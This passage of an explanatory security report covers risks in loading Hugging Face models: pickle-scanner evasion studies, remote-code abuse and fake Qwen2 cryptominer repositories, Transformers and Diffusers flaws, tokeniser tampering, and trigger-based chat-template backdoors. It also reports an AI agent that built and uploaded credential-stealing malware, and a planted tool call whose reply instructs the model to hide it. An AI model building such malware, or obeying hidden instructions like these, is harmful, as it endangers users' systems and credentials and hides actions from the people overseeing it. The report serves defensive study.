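In the newest count, Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found pickle-based files in 929 of them (9.3%), including repositories published by OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. The most popular of these models had 7.2 million monthly downloads, though again this doesn't measure how many machines were infected.

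Kellas and colleagues found a much higher share, 44.9%, for March 2025. They looked at 16,661 repositories of all ages with at least 1,000 monthly downloads, so one can't conclude from the two figures that pickle lost most of its share in a year. Old models stay popular for a long time, and in March 2025, 29 of the 100 most downloaded models were available only in pickle format.

The two teams also counted differently. Kellas and colleagues went by file extensions, which can mislead. Qin and colleagues checked 1,266 files that had extensions suggesting pickle but no Hugging Face scan result, and found that 580 did not need pickle.

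Publishers of new, popular models seem to have mostly stopped using pickle, but a team that chooses a well-established older embedding model or reranker still has a good chance of finding pickle files in the repository.

### How scanners read a pickle file

A program can list the instructions in a pickle without carrying them out, and most scanners start from such a list. They differ in how they judge the names they find:

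- ModelScan, an open-source scanner from the security company Protect AI, uses a forbidden list. It raises an alarm if the file names a function known to be dangerous.
- Fickling, from Trail of Bits, uses a permitted list and raises an alarm for everything else.
- PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, has both kinds of list. If a name is on neither, the user has to decide.
- ModelTracer, a research tool, traces behaviour. It loads the file and records what the process asks of the operating system, such as starting a program or opening a connection. This runs the file, so it has to happen in isolation, and it only reveals what the file does on that occasion.

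Hugging Face scans every uploaded file and shows the names each pickle imports next to the file, with suspicious ones highlighted. It also displays scan results from outside companies. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog, JFrog's scanner examines the code it finds in a weights file, because such code isn't always malicious. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on Protect AI says that company's Guardian service covers pickle, Keras and other formats and benefits from bug hunters' reports.

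A list of forbidden functions is bound to have gaps. Few Python functions are obviously dangerous, but many harmless-looking ones pass their input to a dangerous one. These harmless-looking functions are spread across Python's standard library and thousands of packages, and new versions keep adding more.

Lists of permitted functions have the opposite problem of flagging harmless models, since each machine-learning library needs its own functions to rebuild its models. Some functions also have both legitimate and malicious uses. YOLO models use Python's getattr, which fetches a named part of an object, to restore their detection layer, but an attacker can use it to reach something dangerous. A scanner that checks only function names can't distinguish these uses, so it must either allow getattr, which attackers can exploit, or flag harmless YOLO models.

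A scanner can also fail before it checks the contents against any list. A pickle often sits inside an archive or a compressed file, which the scanner opens with its own code. If that code behaves differently from the library's, the scanner may examine less than the library later loads.

In February 2025, the software security company ReversingLabs described two malicious models on Hugging Face that exploited such a mismatch, and named the technique nullifAI. The pickle began with instructions that gave the attacker a command line on the victim's machine, and the file was broken after that point. Hugging Face's scanner checked that a file was valid before looking for dangerous functions, but the pickle machine starts running instructions immediately. ReversingLabs reproduced this with its own test file, which wrote to the disk before loading failed with an error.

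heise online's report *Hugging Face* describes a screenshot showing that two other scanners had found no problem with one of the models. Both models used an unusual compression format, so PyTorch's standard loading function couldn't open them. ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a trial of the method than a campaign. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours after they were reported and changed its scanner to handle broken files.

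### How far evasion can go

In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) looked for such gaps systematically by testing four scanners: the open-source versions of PickleScan and ModelScan, and the services that Hugging Face and Protect AI ran on Hugging Face's site.

Researchers examined five libraries that load models and found 22 routes by which a model file can reach the pickle virtual machine, most of them through some combination of archives and compression. To test whether four scanners followed these routes, they placed the same obviously dangerous function at the end of each one. All four scanners missed it on 19 of the 22. The researchers also found nine kinds of file irregularity that make a scanner stop with an error but still allow the library to load the file. Seven of them worked against every scanner.

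Next they searched for functions missing from the forbidden lists. An analysis program picked out candidates from Python's standard library and three common packages, and the language model DeepSeek-V3 wrote and corrected a working example for each. This gave 104 usable functions, and manual work brought the total to 133. Protect AI's service did best but still missed 89% of them, while the other scanners missed nearly all.

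Liu and colleagues built these files themselves, so the 89% figure reflects what a capable attacker could get past the scanners. The share of real malware that gets through could be far lower. The study included no harmless models, so it has no false-alarm rate. It also tested 2025 versions of the scanners, and Protect AI upgraded its service after receiving the team's reports.

Some causes are harder to remove. When the researchers reported two routes in NVIDIA's NeMo toolkit, NVIDIA closed one and postponed fixing the other for a year because it saw no way to do so without making the application unusable. NeMo also disables PyTorch's weights-only loading.

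Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (*ShadowPickle*, 2026) later ran current scanner versions on 57 files from the function search. PickleScan caught seven and ModelScan caught none. Fickling and weights-only loading, which both use allowlists, stopped all 57.

The main attack in ShadowPickle targets lists of permitted names. Python looks up each name in the code on the machine, so a permitted name leads to the attacker's code if the victim has installed a tampered package that replaces a standard part of Python. That is a demanding requirement, but the pickle file itself looks ordinary.

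Pradhan and colleagues made three malicious versions of each of 1,000 harmless models. Two versions called code in an additional package or file, and the third relied on the tampered standard component. They also collected 3,000 harmless models to measure false alarms. On the third version, the five tools they tested failed in 63% of cases on average, but that average combines very different results:

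| Tool | Caught, of 1,000 models that relied on a tampered component | False alarms among 3,000 harmless models |
|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 0 | 0 |
| Weights-only loading | 39 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | 821 | 0 |
| Fickling, default check | 1,000 | 2,834 |

Weights-only loading stopped all 2,000 models of the other two versions. None of Hugging Face's scanners flagged an uploaded example of the third.

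The 63% therefore shouldn't worry a team that controls what it installs. An attacker who can get a tampered package onto the server can usually run code there without any model, since importing a package runs its code. But a clean scan of the weights doesn't show whether the packages that a model card asks people to install are safe. Of the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories, 31 contained a list of such packages. Pradhan and colleagues also wrote patches that check the Python installation for tampering, which improved both weights-only loading and Fickling.

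### Fitting the permitted list to the model

Fickling's false alarms in that test come largely from its default list, which allows little beyond a few basic Python types. Trail of Bits also offers a list for machine learning, which it built from the imports in 3,000 pickle files from the top Hugging Face repositories, according to its post *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025). The list includes a function only if it can't run code, read or change parts of objects, import anything else or start another round of deserialization.

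With this list, Fickling caught every malicious file in Trail of Bits' own test and classified 99% of the harmless ones correctly. The company had made the malicious files by inserting harmful instructions into clean files from public Hugging Face repositories. The list also came from popular models on that site, so Fickling may do worse with an unusual library.

PickleBall, the tool by Kellas and colleagues, goes further and derives a separate list for each library. It analyses the library's source code before anybody opens the model:

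1. It starts with the class of model that the library is supposed to return.
2. If the class defines its own function for rebuilding an object, PickleBall permits that function and goes on to the types of its arguments.
3. Otherwise it permits the class, then goes through its subclasses and the types of its fields.
4. It repeats this for every new type until there are none left.

PickleBall produces a list of names that a pickle may import and a much shorter list of functions that it may call. For sentence_transformers, the lists have 1,087 and 61 entries. If a file imports a name that isn't permitted, PickleBall substitutes an empty placeholder and raises an error only if something tries to use it. This lets models load even if they contain unneeded records left over from training.

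The test set contained 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. Of the malicious models, 82 came from earlier searches of Hugging Face, and Kellas and colleagues made the other two to get past scanners.

| Tool | Malicious models missed, of 84 | Harmless models flagged or refused, of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 9 | 16 |
| ModelTracer | 40 | 0 |
| Weights-only loading | 0 | 95 |
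| PickleBall | 0 | 51 |

PickleBall blocked about one in five harmless models, mostly YOLO models. Preparing a list took a median of 14 seconds per library, and loading was barely slower than normal. However, five of the 16 libraries needed manual changes of roughly 10 to 100 lines before the analysis could handle them. PickleBall also requires each model's library and class to be specified in advance, which is reasonable for an integrator with three models but impractical for a registry with millions.

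In principle, an attacker could also combine permitted functions in a harmful way, but Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack on PickleBall or weights-only loading.

### Looking at how a function is used

DITTO, the scanner by Qin and colleagues, tries to resolve the getattr problem by examining what the file does with a function. It finds the pickle with the library's own loading code, so it doesn't rely on assumptions about how the library opens an archive. It then imitates the pickle machine, running routine instructions as usual but only recording any step that would import, call or change something outside PyTorch's permitted list.

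The full record is often long, so DITTO keeps only the steps connected to a suspicious name, which cuts the average number of steps from 2,995 to 404. A language model, by default DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reads the remaining steps and decides whether they look like rebuilding a model or like an attack. For example, fetching the detection layer of a YOLO model counts as rebuilding, but running text as code does not.

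Qin and colleagues tested DITTO on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files:

| Scanner | Files it could scan, of 1,051 | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | 1,033 | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling, default check | 1,039 | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| DITTO | 1,051 | 0% | 0.7% |

The percentages leave out files that a scanner couldn't open, which makes the older scanners look better. Seven of the malicious files used loading routes from *The Art of Hide and Seek*, and PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling couldn't open any of them. PickleScan's 0% therefore means that it caught every malicious file it could open.

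DITTO's own figure needs some caution as well. Even if the 92 malicious files were a random sample of all malicious pickles, no misses in 92 would be compatible with a true miss rate of about 3%. They weren't a random sample, since 83 of them came from PickleBall's test set. (Qin and colleagues removed one model from that set because they found it harmless on inspection, so the labels in this field aren't perfectly reliable either.)

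The results also depend heavily on the language model. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, which were mostly demonstrations that did no real damage. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it made no mistakes. With the default model, 7 of the 20 false alarms over three runs contradicted the model's reasoning, which identified no problem.

An attacker can also add text to the file to mislead the language model. DITTO still recognised the attack in a preliminary test, but an attacker could keep trying different wordings. DITTO takes about four seconds per file, while the other tools take a quarter of a second or less. The delay matters little to a company with three models, but it becomes substantial for a registry that scans many files.

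### What a clean scan is worth

Registries and researchers disagree about how much scanning achieves. The argument for it is that it catches most known malware with little overhead. In Pradhan and colleagues' own data, PickleScan and ModelScan each caught 84 of 85 malicious models from an earlier collection. Scanning also improves as people report gaps, as it did after nullifAI. Hugging Face says in its documentation that the import scan is "not 100% foolproof" and leaves the final check to the user.

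Researchers argue that users trust clean scan results too much. Trail of Bits uploaded a malicious test file to Hugging Face, and the scanners there didn't flag it. Liu and colleagues add that frequent warnings about harmless files lead people to ignore warnings.

There is good evidence for that last complaint. Among 8,859 recent pickle files with a Hugging Face scan result, Qin and colleagues found 2,998 labeled "caution", about a third, and another 21 labeled "unsafe". They inspected all 21 by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were ordinary YOLO models.

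Some false alarms are unavoidable when malware is rare. If one pickle file in 1,000 is malicious, a scanner that catches every malicious file and flags 0.7% of the harmless ones, DITTO's rate, produces about seven false alarms for each real detection. At PickleScan's rate of 28.7%, the scanner would produce about 287.

The 84 out of 85 result is also less impressive than it looks, because researchers compiled that collection with their own detector, so it contains only malware that a detector could find. And since PickleScan and ModelScan are free to download, an attacker can test a file against them before uploading it.

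On balance, the researchers have the better argument for an integrator. Scanning is worthwhile for a registry because it removes crude and recycled attacks for everybody. But the dishwasher company learns little from a clean result on a file whose author wanted to get past the scanner. Refusing pickle altogether, or loading it only in weights-only mode with an up-to-date PyTorch, protects the company better than any label on the registry's website. If it accepts only safetensors weights, it doesn't need a pickle scan of them.

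## How code and settings in a model repository run

Loading a model can run a stranger's code on an integrator's machine even if the repository's safetensors weights are clean. Some models come with remote code, Python files that the library has to run before it can load the weights. Hugging Face's libraries should run this code only if the developer sets the trust_remote_code flag to True. The flag is off by default.

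### Why some models include Python files

Weights are only numbers, so the library needs a program that specifies which ones to combine and in what order. Transformers includes such programs for the architectures, or model designs, that its developers have added. The dishwasher company's embedding model uses one of these architectures, Qwen3, so it loads with the flag off.

A research group with a new model design can't rely on the library to include the code for it. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model with a new way of recording word positions. If the group published only the weights, every user would have to write the missing code, so the group puts its own Python files in the repository. If the library's maintainers later add the design, people can load the model without those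 files.

Most remote code has a legitimate purpose, and an integrator that refuses all of it cannot use some new models, at least for a while.

### What the library does when the flag is on

The config.json file tells the library which code to use. For an imaginary embedding model, the relevant part could look like this:

```json
{
  "model_type": "example-embedder",
  "auto_map": {
    "AutoConfig": "configuration_example.ExampleConfig",
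    "AutoModel": "modeling_example.ExampleModel"
  }
}
```

The last entry tells the library to find the model's program in the file modeling_example.py, in a class named ExampleModel. Loading then goes like this:

1. The library downloads config.json and finds the entries under auto_map.
2. It checks the flag. If the flag is off and the library has no suitable class of its own, loading stops with an error.
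3. If the flag is on, the library downloads the Python files.
4. It imports them, and Python runs the statements in a file as it imports it.
5. It creates an empty model from the class.
6. It opens the weights file and fills the model with numbers.

Malicious code can cause harm in step 4, before the library opens the weights. This can happen whatever format the weights are in, and even if the repository contains no weights.

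The risk continues after the model loads, because the class from the repository does the computing. Every email the company turns into a vector passes through that class. A dishonest author could leave the loading code clean and put harmful code in the part that handles the text.

### Embedding models and rerankers

Many embedding models are converted language models. Their makers may change the model so that it processes each word using the words after it as well as those before it, and they add a step that condenses the result into one vector. Rerankers instead need a final step that produces a score. If the library doesn't include one of these changes, the makers have to supply the code for it.

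Siddiq and colleagues found that 13% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, roughly 4,800, were labeled "feature extraction", which covers models that turn their input into vectors. Only text generation, at 64.4%, was more common.

Running a stranger's code in the dishwasher company's embedding service would be risky because the service has the company's database password. Once the company has indexed its archive with a model that needs the flag, it has to leave the flag on for as long as it uses that index.

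### Code from a second repository

A publisher with several models of the same design may keep the Python files in one shared repository. The settings then put that repository's name in front of the file name:

```json
"AutoModel": "example-lab/shared-code--modeling_example.ExampleModel"
```

When embedding models load their code from a shared repository, the publisher can correct a mistake once for all of them. But an integrator that pins one of these models pins only its settings and weights, and the code still comes from the current version of the shared repository. If an attacker steals the publisher's token and changes the shared code, the integrator will run the new code the next time it downloads the files, even though the history of the model's own repository shows no change.

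Transformers has a separate option for the version of the code:

```python
AutoModel.from_pretrained(
    "example-lab/embedder",
    revision="a3f9...",        # settings and weights
    code_revision="7d20...",   # Python files in the shared repository
    trust_remote_code=True,
)
```

The two hashes belong to different repositories, so a developer can't use one in place of the other. A developer can tell whether the second is needed by checking config.json for a repository name under auto_map. The same check is useful for an embedding model's modules.json, since it names a class for each processing stage.

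When the code is in the model's own repository, pinning that repository is enough to fix the version of both the code and the settings. Without a pin, the code can come from a later version than the settings. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) reports that some of Transformers' loading routes look up the latest version a second time when they fetch the Python files. If the owner uploads new code between the two lookups, the user's machine downloads it. The library warns that a new file has been downloaded and should be checked for malicious code, but then runs the file. Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged the flaw.

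### How many repositories contain code

Siddiq and colleagues counted repositories with custom code on five platforms. They included a repository if it had the label "custom_code" or contained a Python file with a name that loading libraries look for, such as one beginning with "modeling_". They included every repository from OpenMMLab, a collection of image-recognition models with its own loading library.

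| Platform | Repositories with custom code | All repositories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 36,697 | 2,107,935 | 1.7% |
| OpenCSG | 6,165 | 192,556 | 3.2% |
| ModelScope | 3,193 | 68,736 | 4.6% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 | 100% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 | 100% |

The total is about 46,000 repositories, but some may not need the flag because their Python file is left over from before the library included that design. Many are probably duplicates too. OpenCSG gained 3,863 of its repositories in August 2024, after it added a function for copying repositories from other sites. The researchers link Hugging Face's busiest months to major model releases, which other people then adapt and republish. These copies can include the original's code and its mistakes.

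The researchers next looked for dangerous code. The repositories contained 128,487 Python files, but many were training scripts or other extras. The researchers traced which functions call which to identify 67,009 files that could run while a model loads, then examined those files with four analysis programs.

The results are stronger evidence of careless coding than of attacks. Bandit, which looks for risky habits in Python code, flagged 2,824 of the Hugging Face repositories (7.7%). However, 78% of its findings there were assert statements, which check assumptions and rarely matter for security. YARA, which searches for known signs of malware, had matches in 2,562 repositories, but 83% of the matches were for a 3D graphics format. The paper's conclusion refers to "malicious code" when discussing these matches, while its results section says they are not clear evidence of malware, which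 seems right.

Semgrep, another analysis program, found 1,557 places in the Hugging Face code that used pickle with PyTorch, so a repository may offer its weights as safetensors and still contain code that opens a pickle file. Bandit also found 3,803 unsafe downloads from Hugging Face in the code. If a model's code downloads more files without fixing their version, an integrator who pins both the model and the code can still receive files that have changed.

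The researchers also ran ClamAV, PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit, four scanners for malware or unsafe model files. None reported anything in the code that runs during loading. These tools mainly examine saved model files, so the lack of findings doesn't show that the Python code was harmless.

### The fake Qwen2 models

Somebody began to exploit this gap in September 2026. Researchers at the security company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven Hugging Face accounts (Antipov, 2026, *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*). The repositories posed as small test versions of Qwen2, an older Qwen language model. They targeted people who use Xinference or GPUStack to run models on servers with graphics processors.

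If the user had allowed remote code, the attacker's malicious program started before the model loaded, without needing a flaw in any software. The most popular repository, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, contained no model. Its script installed a program that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker, disguised it as a Linux system process and restarted it whenever it stopped. The script also removed other people's mining programs. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access to the server.

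The researchers found the first wave through backup files that the attacker had accidentally left in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope deleted the connected accounts, but 19 more repositories appeared a few days later. A later version could break out of its container and take over the host server. By 31 October, Hugging Face had blocked the main repository, but a copy under another account was still available.

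The 31 repositories had more than 32,000 downloads, of which qwen2-tiny accounted for 28,412. The researchers warn that the download count is not the number of infected servers. Other evidence shows that the attack had victims, though perhaps not many. The attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000 in Pearl, a cryptocurrency. The researchers also saw nine machines, probably from one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed.

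Hugging Face's automatic checks did not flag the Python code. The scanners from Protect AI and JFrog searched for known malware and dangerous file formats, and did not detect what the code was doing.

A user could have noticed something odd without a scanner, because Transformers has included the Qwen2 architecture since 2024 and an ordinary Qwen2 model doesn't need remote code. When a repository is described as containing a well-known architecture but won't load without `trust_remote_code=True`, the team should find out why before going further.

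### The AI agent that stole its own passwords

On 24 November 2026, a new Hugging Face account published llama-3.2-1b-tuned, supposedly an adapted version of Meta's Llama model. When loaded, its files collected passwords and access tokens from the user's machine and saved them to the attacker's Hugging Face repository. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes JFrog's findings.

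The attacker's own machine was the first to run the code, 14 seconds after the upload. It sent back data that included an OpenAI key, a database password and a list of tasks. From this, JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the model. The agent was ARTEX, a system for carrying out attacks, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog doesn't know who was directing it.

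The fake Llama contained malicious code in three places: the Python files named in config.json, two pickle files and the chat template. The default settings of PyTorch 2.6 and later block the pickle files. Transformers blocks the template's attack by rendering chat templates in a restricted environment, but some model servers have no such restriction. No similar protection stopped the Python files, which ran if the user had set the `trust_remote_code` flag.

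Five hours later, the same account, under a different name, uploaded mistral-7b-utterance, which had no weights. Hugging Face displayed no warning, and there was no pickle file for a scanner to examine. This version searched for model folders and database settings, and ThreatRoundup suggests that the attacker was targeting a particular model-serving platform.

Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. The episode still reflects poorly on scanning, because the agent produced a version that drew no warning within a few hours, and starting again under another name would take little effort.

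### When code ran with the flag off

An integrator that never set the flag would have been safe from the Python files in both campaigns, as long as the library blocked repository code when the flag was off. In 2026, researchers disclosed flaws in two of Hugging Face's libraries that let a repository run code even with the flag off.

Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes a vulnerability in Transformers, CVE-2026-4372. The library copied every entry from a downloaded config.json into its own settings, including entries that only the library was supposed to set. One of these selects the code for attention, the step in which a model relates the parts of a text to each other. Transformers can download fast versions of this code, called kernels, from Hugging Face. One extra line in a model's config.json was therefore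 enough to direct the library to an attacker's repository, where it would download and run the Python code without checking the `trust_remote_code` flag.

Pluto reports that the flaw affects versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only on machines with the optional kernels package. The official vulnerability record, MITRE's *Arbitrary Remote Code Execution via `_attn_implementation_internal` Config Injection in huggingface/transformers* (2026), lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. Both sources list 5.3.0 as the fixed version, so a team with any older version should upgrade. The `_attn_implementation_internal` setting should not appear in a downloaded config.json, and a team that finds it there should treat the file as suspicious.

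According to Pluto Security, the vulnerable versions of Transformers had about 232 million downloads in the 27 weeks before the fix. Download counts don't measure how many machines were at risk, and the kernels package had only about 1.7 million downloads over the same period. Pluto says the package is standard on servers with graphics processors, but these figures suggest that most Transformers installations didn't have it. Pluto's report describes no real attacks using the flaw.

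Pluto reported the problem on 23 February 2026, and Hugging Face released the fix on 4 March. But the release notes mentioned "a security vulnerability" only in passing, among other kernel fixes. The public vulnerability record followed 81 days later, and SiliconANGLE (2026) covered the findings on 4 June. During those months, companies that upgrade their libraries only when they have a good reason had little indication that they should. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads.

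The new version ignores the dangerous entry and a similar one. It also requires the flag for kernels outside Hugging Face's official collection. Pluto would have preferred a list of permitted settings to a list of forbidden ones, and researchers make the same complaint about pickle scanners.

The other library is Diffusers, which loads models that generate images, video and audio. Zaban and Shani, of the security company Zafran, describe three entries in the vulnerability database that share a cause. Diffusers checked for custom code while downloading a repository, but decided separately which code to load.

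| Flaw | Severity, out of 10 | How code got past the check |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44827 | 8.8 | The check and the loader used different rules for recognising custom code |
| CVE-2026-45804 | 7.5 | The library checked the settings first and downloaded the other files afterwards, so an owner could change the repository in between |
| CVE-2026-44513 | 8.8 | The check covered only the model's own repository and only downloads, so it missed code from a second repository or from a folder on disk |

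The second flaw was hard to exploit because the owner had about 0.3 seconds to make the change. The attack worked only when somebody was downloading the files for the first time. Zaban and Shani think the owner of a popular repository could have exploited it against some users by switching versions back and forth. Pinning would have prevented this, since both requests would have gone to the same commit.

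The last flaw could have especially affected companies careful enough to copy a repository to their own disk and load the model from there. Diffusers had nothing to download in that case, so it never ran the check, and any malicious code in the copy would have run without permission.

Version 0.38.0 fixed all three flaws by moving the check to the point where the library loads the code. Zaban and Shani date the release to 30 April, while *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) gives 1 May.

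PyTorch's weights-only loading had failed in a similar way a year earlier, as Pluto points out. In each case, the documentation described a safe way to load a model, but a neighbouring part of the library ran code anyway. Hugging Face's own systems also had trouble keeping data from running as code. According to Zaban and Shani, the July 2026 breach began with a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's data-processing machines. It is therefore unwise to load an unfamiliar model in a process that holds important passwords, even with every safety option on.

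### Whether the flag is an informed choice

Running remote code is arguably the user's own decision, because the flag is off by default and the developer has to change a line of code to enable it. The error message in Diffusers includes the Python file's name, a link to it and a note that the user can inspect it. A programmer can read this file, unlike weights. On this view, everyone whose server mined cryptocurrency through a fake Qwen2 model had agreed to run a stranger's program.

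This fairly describes a team that reads the code and understands what it is allowing. But the same error message ends with an instruction to pass `trust_remote_code=True`, which a developer who only wants the model to load will read as a technical fix. Example code on Hugging Face's model cards may also include the flag, and Siddiq and colleagues found that such examples lack a warning about the risk.

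Some users also misunderstand the option. Siddiq and colleagues read 612 online discussions, mostly on GitHub, about this flag and its equivalent for PyTorch Hub. Many users thought the flag only allowed the library to load descriptive information about a model. Others confused it with the choice of a version and believed that setting one also set the other. The researchers found the discussions by searching for the flag's name, so people who were having trouble with it are bound to be overrepresented, and we can't tell from the study what share of users have these misunderstandings.

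Even a developer who understands the flag may be allowing code they have not read to run. They might read modeling_example.py in March and find nothing wrong with it. Unless they pin the code, they are also allowing the version that the publisher uploads in June to run, along with anything the code downloads.

With this permission, a developer also can't let a Python file define a model while forbidding it to read passwords or open network connections. As of October 2025, none of the five platforms that Siddiq and colleagues compared fully isolated custom code during loading. Developers who want those limits have to build them separately.

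The reply therefore holds for a team that has read the files, pinned the model and its code, and restricted what the process can reach. Many other users choose to set the flag without understanding the risk. The dishwasher company can avoid needing the flag by choosing models whose architectures Transformers already includes, such as the company's Qwen3 embedding model.

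## How tokeniser files and chat templates can be altered

A company that refuses pickle files and remote code can still get altered text from its models. An attacker who edits a tokeniser or a chat template can change the model's input, or the output the company's software receives, without changing the weights.

### A sentence in numbers

A tokeniser's vocabulary is a list that pairs pieces of text with numbers. NVIDIA gives an example on its technical blog, using the tokeniser of Google's BERT language model. The sentence "deny all unauthorized users" becomes six numbers, of which the first and last mark the beginning and the end:

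| Piece | (beginning) | deny | all | unauthorized | users | (end) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 101 | 9772 | 2035 | 24641 | 5198 | 102 |

The model computes only with the numbers. To turn numbers back into text, the tokeniser uses the same list in the other direction.

In a Hugging Face repository, the tokeniser's list of text pieces and their numbers is usually in tokenizer.json, a plain text file. Anyone who can write to the repository, or to the cached copy on the integrator's disk, can change which number a piece of text gets. Blockchain News' *Ensuring Integrity* summarises an example from NVIDIA in which "deny" gets the number that belongs to "allow". When a user types "deny all unauthorized users", the model receives "allow all unauthorized users". NVIDIA calls this an encoding attack. In a decoding attack, the model receives the correct input, but the tokeniser turns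 some of the numbers it outputs into the wrong text.

Embedding models and rerankers don't write text, so only encoding attacks affect them. Suppose an altered vocabulary gave "leaking" the number for "noisy", and the dishwasher company used it for both its archive and new emails. Its search could then no longer distinguish the two complaints. Everything else would work as before, so a general test of search quality could easily miss the problem.

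Tokeniser files also change by accident. Trend Micro's *When Tokenizers Drift* warns that after a bug or an unchecked edit, the same text may be split into two or three times as many tokens. This raises computing costs and leaves less room for the rest of the input. An attacker could make such a change on purpose to run up a company's bill.

### What one changed entry can do

HiddenLayer, the company that found the fake Privacy Filter, demonstrated decoding attacks in May 2026. *Tokenizer Tampering* (Divyanshu, 2026) describes three demonstrations on Microsoft's language model Phi-4, each of which changed a single vocabulary entry. Most involved tool calls, which are structured requests that an application carries out for the model, such as opening a web page or running a command.

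Divyanshu first changed the text for "://", which follows "https" in a web address and has a single token ID in Phi-4. The new text sent requests through another server. The model predicted the same token IDs as before, but every address it wrote now led to that server first. The server could record each request and pass it on to the real site, so the user still got the right page. According to Blizine (2026), this would show an attacker every address the model uses, along with any credentials in those requests.

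In the second demonstration, the tokeniser entry for a command that lists files was changed to a command that deletes a settings file. When the user asked for a list of files, the model produced the correct token ID, but the application received the deletion command.

The third entry was the bracket that ends a list of tool calls. The new text added another tool call before the bracket, so each legitimate call came with a second one that the model had not generated. In HiddenLayer's test, the extra call sent the machine's environment variables, including passwords and access keys, to a server the researchers controlled. The server's reply included an instruction not to mention the extra call.

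These are demonstrations on a prepared system. HiddenLayer's post doesn't describe a criminal using the technique or give a success rate. But the tokeniser makes the substitution whenever the model produces that number, so the substitution doesn't require the model to follow a malicious instruction. That consistency also makes the attack easier to notice in some settings. If the dishwasher company's model put a link to a manual in a draft, the employee might see the strange address before sending it, but nobody would check the address first if an agent opened the link by itself.

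The attack works with safetensors, ONNX (another common model format) and GGUF. Models in the first two formats usually come with a tokenizer.json, while a GGUF file contains its own copy of the vocabulary. Fine-tuning doesn't rebuild the vocabulary, so models fine-tuned from the altered repository also contain the change.

Aviatrix, a cloud security company, reports that the attack does not affect models used through Hugging Face's hosted Inference API, though HiddenLayer's own post doesn't discuss this. Those models are probably unaffected because the host runs the tokeniser on its own servers, so an altered copy on the customer's disk has no effect. A host that itself loaded an altered tokeniser would still send its customers altered text.

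ControlPlane's *Tampered Tokenizers* reports that no public scanner for altered tokenisers existed when HiddenLayer published its work. The altered file is plain text with the same structure as any other tokeniser file. An integrator can still find the change by comparing the file with the original trainer's copy. The comparison would show one different line among tens of thousands, but it doesn't help if the attacker has changed the original.

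### What goes into a chat template and what comes out

A chat program stores a conversation as a list of messages. Each message has text and a role: "system" for the company's standing instructions, "user" for the person writing and "assistant" for the model. The chat template takes this list as input. Most templates are written in Jinja2, a small programming language for filling in documents, which has conditions and loops.

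For Ms Okafor's email, the template produces a text with these parts, in order:

| Part | Who wrote it |
|---|---|
| A marker that opens the system section | The template's author |
| Instructions on how to draft a reply | The company |
| Markers that close the system section and open the user's turn | The template's author |
| Five past cases and the new email | Staff, earlier customers and Ms Okafor |
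| Markers that close the user's turn and open the model's turn | The template's author |

A template can add whole sentences, as well as markers, to the text the model receives. The chat window normally displays only the stored messages, so the user does not see what the template added. The company's logs will not show it either if they record only the messages.

Legitimate templates also add hidden sentences. If the application offers tools, the template in ggml-org's *Qwen3.5-0.8B-GGUF* adds instructions for requesting one. For questions that need no tool, the model is instructed to answer normally and "not tell the user about function calls". This is sensible for a chatbot, but it means a reviewer can't treat every hidden sentence, or even every request for secrecy, as a sign of an attack.

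Pillar Security, an AI security company, showed in July 2025 how to abuse this. Fogel (2025), in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, described GGUF files whose templates contained malicious instructions. A larger study with Fujitsu Research followed, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, and it gives an exact definition. Call the conversation *m*, the original template's output *T*(*m*), the attacker's instruction *π* and the trigger phrase *τ*. The poisoned template *T′* then follows two rules:

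- If the latest user message contains *τ*, then *T′*(*m*) is *π* followed by *T*(*m*).
- Otherwise, *T′*(*m*) = *T*(*m*).

A poisoned chat template can add an attacker's instruction when an email contains a particular phrase, and otherwise produce exactly the same text as the original. A company can therefore test a model on thousands of emails without the phrase and find nothing unusual. When the phrase does appear, the template places the attacker's instruction before the company's own, in a position that models are trained to obey.

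A chat-template backdoor needs no training and does not change the weights. The attacker takes a published GGUF file, adds fewer than ten lines to its chat template and uploads the result under another account. Integrators often get GGUF files from third-party accounts because many model developers release only full-precision weights and leave the conversion to others.

### How well poisoned templates work

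Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. In the first experiment, the hidden instruction told the model to give plausible but wrong answers, and the trigger was a polite request to answer precisely. Each model answered 500 factual questions in each of four conditions. Average accuracy came out as follows:

| | Original template | Poisoned template |
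|---|---|---|
| Question without the trigger phrase | 89.6% | Within about 2 points of the original |
| Question with the trigger phrase | Within about 2 points of the original | 14.8% |

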